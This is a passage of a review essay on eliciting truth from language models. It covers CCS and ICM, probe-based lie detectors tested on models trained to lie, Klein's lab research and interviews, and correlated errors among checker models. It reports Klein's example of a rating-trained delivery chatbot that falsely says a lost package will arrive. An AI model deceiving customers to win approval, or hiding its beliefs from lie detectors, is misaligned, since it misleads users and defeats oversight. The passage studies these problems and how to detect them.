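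*Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes* (2025) trained supervised and unsupervised probes on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. It explains that a supervised probe needs the feature to be present in the activations, but an unsupervised probe needs it to be the most prominent difference within the contrast pairs.

CCS probes were more predictable than supervised probes in the Bob experiments. They rarely switched to Bob's answers, and their accuracy on Alice's easy questions was a good guide to their accuracy on Bob's questions. In later layers, supervised probes sometimes followed the model's output. But the experiments can't show whether either kind of probe tracks truth or informed human opinion, because Alice's correct answers are also what a well-informed person would say.

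### Repairing CCS

Laurito and colleagues tried to remove distracting features before training the probe. They averaged the activations of the two halves of each pair, which cancels the differences between them, including which half is true. They then grouped similar averages into clusters and subtracted the means separately within each cluster.

In the banana example, this puts the "Banana" prompts in one cluster and the "Shed" prompts in another. Every "positive" text in the banana cluster scores +1 on the unwanted direction, so their mean is +1 and subtracting it leaves zero. The difference between true and false remains because each cluster contains both positive and negative reviews.

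On Mistral 7B, cluster normalization raised the accuracy of CCS from 53 to 77 per cent with random words and from 56 to 77 per cent with Alice's stated opinion. Supervised probes scored 94 and 85 per cent respectively. Cluster normalization made almost no difference to the effect of prompt wording. It therefore deals with much of the problem of irrelevant features, but Laurito and colleagues say it can't separate a model's knowledge from knowledge it simulates for a character.

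Schouten and Bloem addressed a different weakness of CCS, its dependence on a random starting point. They rewrote it as an eigenproblem, a standard calculation that can be solved exactly and yields a set of directions. Their version performs about as well as the original. The directions could also serve as the list of candidates that Burns wanted, though someone would still have to decide which one represents truth.

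By the time of these repairs, opinion of the original method had become less favorable. In a review posted under Burns's essay, a researcher in technical alignment wrote that plain CCS "does not seem to be a particularly promising technique for eliciting knowledge". The reviewer based this judgment mainly on other people's experiments, including those of Farquhar and colleagues, but praised Burns for attempting something that many had expected to fail and encouraged more work on the problem.

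### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, dropped the probe altogether. Burns's co-authors this time included his earlier critic, Roger. The method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), looks for a set of true/false labels for a whole collection of examples and gives each set the score

U = α · P − I

P measures how well the model predicts each label from all the others, as a sum of log probabilities. I is the number of logical contradictions, such as two different answers to one sum both labelled true, and α sets the balance between P and I. The search starts from a few random labels, typically eight, then adds or revises one at a time. It keeps changes that raise the score and occasionally accepts one that doesn't, to avoid getting stuck. Finally, the researchers train the model on the labels it produced.

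| Task | CCS (%) | ICM (%) | Training on supplied labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking school mathematics | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| TruthfulQA | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 |

CCS had the benefit of its best layer and the better of its two labellings. But ICM retrains the model, while CCS only reads one of its layers, so the comparison is between quite different methods.

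Wen and colleagues say that mutual prediction answers the objection of Farquhar and colleagues, because labels must reflect a single concept to predict one another well. That rules out arbitrary sorting, but the labels could still reflect what most people believe, which is also a single concept. Wen and colleagues' strongest evidence against this possibility comes from guessing whether a man or a woman wrote a blog post, which people do poorly. ICM was right about 80 per cent of the time, compared with 60 for human judges, so it was not just reproducing human answers. They also built a task that ICM should fail, in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than guessing, because the idea of a good poem has nothing to do with mentioning the sun.

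*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why methods like ICM can work. Choosing the most coherent answers amounts to choosing those with the shortest description according to the pretrained model, which discourages overfitting. This helps when the truth is the simplest pattern available to the model, but a popular error could be simpler than the truth.

Canavan and colleagues, again including Roger, tested what happens when another pattern is more prominent. One of their datasets contains public statements with separate labels for factual correctness and political leaning. Methods did well when prompted for political leaning, but when prompted for correctness, most of them still sorted the statements by politics. Nobody had deliberately added the political pattern, so this failure is more realistic than the ones involving bananas and sheds. They did not run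 ICM, but they included a method that produces labels of similar accuracy with less compute. Combining several predictors and adding labelled easy examples each helped only partly.

They also mixed mathematics with political value judgements to see whether the methods would be confident about the mathematics and unsure about the judgements. Existing methods did significantly worse on this mix than on ordinary datasets. CCS has particular difficulty here because it needs data with clear positive and negative cases, as *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out.

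### Lie detectors in 2026

Recent tests of probes on lying and role-play raise the Alice problem again. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models play characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist, and collected 8,916 responses that people then reviewed. They tested whether eight existing probes would flag the falsehoods or label them true, as the character would. Many failed, especially at telling correct from incorrect answers given by the same character.

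Lies are harder to detect in models that have been trained to lie. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 models to say the opposite of what they believed, and used their written reasoning to verify the hidden beliefs. In tests on 31 models that were only prompted to lie, the largest with a trillion parameters, four detectors worked better on more capable models. The two activation probes and a detector based on output probabilities did much worse on the 13 models trained to lie. Mallen and colleagues had better results with Bob, but they tested each probe on the same model and kind of question they had trained it on.

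Only one detector performed well in Cooney's test, a judge that reads the model's written reasoning. It averaged 82 per cent accuracy across lies and honest answers, partly because Cooney had selected models whose hidden beliefs were visible in that reasoning.

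## What else have Klein and his lab contributed on truthfulness?

Most of Klein's later papers on truthfulness study how models and researchers handle conflicting information, rather than examining a model's activations. Five papers from 2024 and 2025 show the range of this work. Klein is not the first author of any of them, and the models tested are now old.

### Evidence, disagreement and contradiction

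A language model that searches the web before answering often finds sources that contradict each other. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) collected contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and paired each with real web pages that argue for different answers. They found that a page's relevance to the question influenced the models most, while scientific references and a neutral tone, which people consider important, made little difference.

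Ignoring references is partly reasonable, since anyone can attach them to a false claim. But relevance is no better a guide to truth, because a page written to spread a myth about aspartame is highly relevant to the question. Wan and colleagues conclude that developers need to filter misinformation out of the documents a model searches, and may need to train models to weigh evidence more as people do. The second suggestion raises the problem that motivated CCS, because a model trained to judge evidence as people do will share their mistakes.

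CCS also assumes that exactly one statement in each contrast pair is true. On a question such as whether a joke is offensive, people may disagree without any of them being wrong. Klein has worked on this kind of disagreement with Eve Fleisig in several papers. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) is a position paper about treating disagreement among annotators (the people who label data) as information instead of error. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues including Klein (2025) tested common methods for removing spammers, annotators who answer carelessly to collect their pay. On subjective tasks, these methods often removed people who disagreed with the majority and left the spammers in. With every method they tested, removing more than about 5 per cent of annotators moved the average label further from its true value. Most spammers gave answers that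 were statistically similar to everyone else's, and the rest tended to repeat one fixed answer, so filters based on unusual variation tend to miss them.

Two more papers from 2025 are closer to the logic of CCS. FactTrack, by Lyu, Yang and colleagues including Klein (2025), looks for contradictions in story outlines. It breaks each event into small facts, works out when each fact holds, and compares new facts with those already recorded. "Anna owns the house" and "Anna does not own the house" contradict each other only if they apply at the same time. With the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, FactTrack performed about as well as a simpler method using the much stronger GPT-4. Like CCS, it checks for consistency, which a false story can also have, but it differs from CCS in keeping its facts in a record that a person can read.

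In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues including Klein (2025) tested whether models update their expectations about a biased coin as Bayes' rule requires. For example, if your initial belief carries the weight of ten flips, eight of them heads, and you then see 30 heads in 100 flips, you should expect heads with probability 38/110, or about 35 per cent. The models often started with a poor initial belief but updated it roughly as the rule requires. The flips in the prompt also outweighed an explicit instruction about the coin's bias.

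### Plausibility engines

Klein gave two long podcast interviews in April 2026, one to Bronsdon on Chain of Thought and one to Beyond The Prompt, for the episode *Nobody Is Getting New Manager Training for Their AI Team*. His company, Scaled Cognition, sells an alternative to the models he criticised in them.

Klein told Bronsdon that developers had built "plausibility engines" when users wanted something that tells the truth. His explanation starts with early speech recognisers, which could match sounds to words but could not tell "no" from "know", so engineers added a language model to estimate which words a person was more likely to have said. Today's models draw on far more context, but Klein argues that they still do the same job. Asked for the population of Berkeley, a model produces a number typical of a city's population. The number may be right if the model saw it often enough in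 training, but the sentence reads the same whether it is right or wrong.

A hallucination is hard to notice because it is a false statement as fluent and confident as a true one. Klein contrasts chatbots with older technology. A bad machine translation usually read badly, and a search engine returned enough irrelevant pages to remind people to check. A chatbot returns a finished answer, often without a source to inspect.

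According to Klein, clients come to his company, Scaled Cognition, complaining about how often their existing AI system hallucinates, and when the company examines the output, the true rate is often five times what they had noticed. The errors they miss include a refund policy that sounds normal but isn't the client's, and a genuine policy that applies to a different class of customer. Clients surely undercount, because they can't count errors they don't see. The figure of five is less certain, because Klein gave no data for it, the clients had come to him because they were unhappy with their systems, and his company benefits from a high count. He also said in the same interview that people rarely agree on what counts as a hallucination, and a broader definition would by itself raise the multiple.

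Klein thinks people are badly prepared to catch these errors. Someone who lets a model write an email becomes an editor instead of a writer. He considers editing the harder job in many cases, but people tend to feel that the work is already finished. He told Beyond The Prompt that he asks models questions in his own areas of expertise. The answers are "sort of right" but almost always have a critical flaw, and he assumes that answers on other subjects are about as bad. That assumption is a sensible precaution, though an expert's questions are probably harder than most people's.

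### Scaled Cognition's remedy

Companies usually try to control a model by writing instructions in its prompt. Klein compares these to hints, because nothing guarantees that the model will follow them. Scaled Cognition's model, APT (for "agentic pre-trained transformer"), is meant to provide guarantees for conversations between a customer and a system that can look up records and take actions such as changing a flight.

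An ordinary language model takes in and produces tokens, and it can output "refunded" whether or not the company has issued a refund. Klein says APT handles actions and pieces of information as distinct objects. The company deploying it can allow or forbid an action, and the system can record where information came from and restrict where it goes. He describes this as a form of metacognition, or knowledge about one's own knowledge, and compares it to a database, which either finds an entry or reports that there is none.

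The training data is also different. A program can learn the board game Go by playing itself because the rules determine which moves are legal and who has won, and a proof checker can verify a solution in mathematics. A conversation with a bank has no comparable built-in check, and Klein warns that a model trained on whatever another model makes up may learn nothing useful. His company therefore simulates customers with goals, an agent bound by policies, and the software the agent operates. It then uses reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that scores well. The quality of the training depends heavily on how the company scores these conversations, which Klein did not explain.

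Klein would also measure success by counting the test scenarios that a system gets right a hundred times in a row, since a business can put those into service. This is much stricter than the usual measure, which is the share of scenarios the system gets right. If a system handles a scenario correctly 99 per cent of the time, and each attempt is independent, its chance of a hundred successes in a row is only 37 per cent.

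The approach makes sense for refunds and bookings, where a policy defines what is allowed and a database holds the facts. It offers less for the questions that motivated the 2022 paper, whose answers nobody knows. A system that reports what is in its database will repeat any error there, and a rule against unauthorised refunds does not ensure that the system has understood what the customer wants.

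Klein has a financial stake in this work through Scaled Cognition, which he co-founded. The company raised $100 million in June 2026 in a round led by Khosla Ventures (Dina, 2026, *Scaled Cognition raises $100M led by Khosla*). The *Wall Street Journal* put its value at about $750 million. Dina also reports the company's claim that its model will not give a wrong answer. In April, Klein made the narrower claim that the design avoids "huge classes" of hallucinations, and he cited no independent test of it in either interview.

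### Can a model tell when it is wrong?

In 2022, Klein and his co-authors reported that a probe could often separate right answers from wrong ones using a model's activations. In April 2026, Klein said of truths and hallucinations that "the model does not internally distinguish between those". Taken literally, this contradicts the 2022 finding.

Much of the conflict disappears once we separate a model that misstates information it has from one that lacks the information. Klein has a good example of the first. A delivery company trains a chatbot to earn high customer ratings. When a customer asks about a package, the chatbot finds in the database that it is lost. Customers give bad ratings to bad news, so the chatbot has learned to say that the package will arrive tomorrow. Because the system has the correct information, a probe might be able to recover it. This kind of case motivated the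 2022 paper. Klein was still using the example in July 2026, in The AI Report's *The Reliability Problem Holding AI Back*.

The question about Berkeley is different because, if the model never learned the population, no probe can extract it. At best, a probe could detect that the model is guessing. Klein thinks most hallucinations are like this. He said that a system that had an explicit notion of the truth and chose not to use it might be deceiving people, but that today's systems are just guessing.

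The 2022 tests also differed in that they typically gave the models a film review or news article and a proposed answer to judge, which is easier than recalling an obscure fact. A probe may also find a pattern that the model doesn't use to produce its answer. So Klein would not contradict himself by believing both that such patterns exist and that models make little use of them.

Even so, "does not internally distinguish" is too strong. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) reviews how well models' confidence separates their right answers from wrong ones. It distinguishes this ability, called discrimination, from calibration, which only requires that confidence match accuracy on average. A model that is right 60 per cent of the time and reports 60 per cent confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't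 help identify its errors.

The usual measure of discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In the studies Yona and colleagues reviewed, the values for realistic factual questions were mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. One method averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task, while GPT-4o-mini scored 0.68 to 0.72 when writing biographies. Models therefore have some information about when they are wrong, but not enough to make them reliable.

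Yona and colleagues simulated a model that gets 25 per cent of its answers wrong and has a discrimination score of 0.71. Cutting its error rate to 5 per cent by having it decline to answer when unsure would also suppress 52 per cent of its correct answers, or 39 for every 100 questions. At a score of 0.85, it would still lose about 28 per cent of its correct answers. The loss falls below 5 per cent only at 0.95 or above, which they say no current method reaches on such questions. This helps explain why developers let models guess. As Klein pointed out, a chatbot that said "I don't know" half the time might be less popular.

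Yona and colleagues conjecture that the information needed to separate truths from errors is often missing from the activations too. Part of their evidence is that truth probes generalise poorly to new kinds of question. This evidence is weak, because the probes may be at fault. In Laurito and colleagues' tests of prompt wording, for example, CCS missed information that a supervised probe could still find. Yona and colleagues also cite better evidence, a 2025 experiment in which Joglekar and colleagues trained models to confess to deliberate violations of safety rules. The models learned to do this, but the habit did not carry over to hallucinations, as one would expect if they knew about the violations but not the errors.

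Yona and colleagues also use the word metacognition for what models lack, but they propose a less drastic remedy than Klein's. They would train ordinary models to express doubt when they would be likely to give a conflicting answer if asked again. A model could do this without knowing the truth, though it would still state some falsehoods with full confidence. Klein has allowed for this kind of progress. When a host of Beyond The Prompt said that Anthropic's Claude had refused to pretend that a business could earn $1,000 a month with no effort, Klein replied that Claude might be repeating a web page or its training. He added that stronger systems "will start to have those sorts of behaviors", and that it is very hard to tell from outside whether a model was aware that it didn't know.

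### Models that check other models

Klein argues that having a second model check the first, a common response to unreliable models, adds little accuracy, because a case that is hard for one model is hard for the other. If each model were right 80 per cent of the time and their errors were independent, both would fail on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent of cases, so the pair would be 96 per cent accurate. Klein says the real figure is more like 82 per cent. Errors also build up over a conversation. Over 20 independent turns, a system that is 96 per cent accurate has a 44 per cent chance of making no mistakes, and one that is 82 per cent accurate has a 2 per cent chance.

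Independent research supports him on the main point. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On a leaderboard with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random choice. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company agreed more, but more accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. If this trend holds, better models will be worse at catching one another's mistakes. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated those less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake.

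Random choice is a low bar, however, because any two test-takers will agree on errors more often than chance. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as to models. The results also don't support Klein's figure of 82 per cent, which would mean that the checker catches only a tenth of the first model's errors. With 60 per cent agreement, a second model that answered independently would disagree with about 40 per cent of the first model's errors even if it got all of those questions wrong. Each disagreement would flag an answer for someone to check, though it wouldn't reveal the right one.

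Newer results are closer to Klein's estimate. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was 84.3 per cent accurate, worse than the best single model at 90.5 per cent, although at least one model answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of the questions. The vote did badly both because the models shared errors and because it gave weaker models the same weight as the best one.

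*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasting. Across 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with typically 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters in earlier research. The real difference may be smaller, because the human figure comes from different questions and a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

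None of these studies tested a checker that could consult a database or run a program. Such a checker would have evidence the first model lacked, so it might not make the same errors. Klein's case is strongest against checkers that rely only on the same kind of training as the first model.

### Risks to society

When Bronsdon asked about AI's effects on society, Klein said one of his biggest fears was that his field is building systems whose output people cannot distinguish from the truth. He expects that as people lose ways to tell the two apart, they will believe either everything or nothing. He thinks both are already happening, and that delegating work to models makes the problem worse because people who stop editing a model's work end up trusting it over their own judgement. He did not discuss CCS, catastrophic risk or AI regulation in either April interview.

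He expects more reinforcement learning to add to the danger, since it would train a system like the delivery chatbot to say false things that people want to hear. He proposes better digital literacy and technology that makes its claims easier to check. Readers have options besides believing everything or believing nothing, because they can often look up a fact even when they can't judge an answer by its style. But that takes effort, and there may be no source to check for the questions that concerned Klein and his co-authors in 2022.
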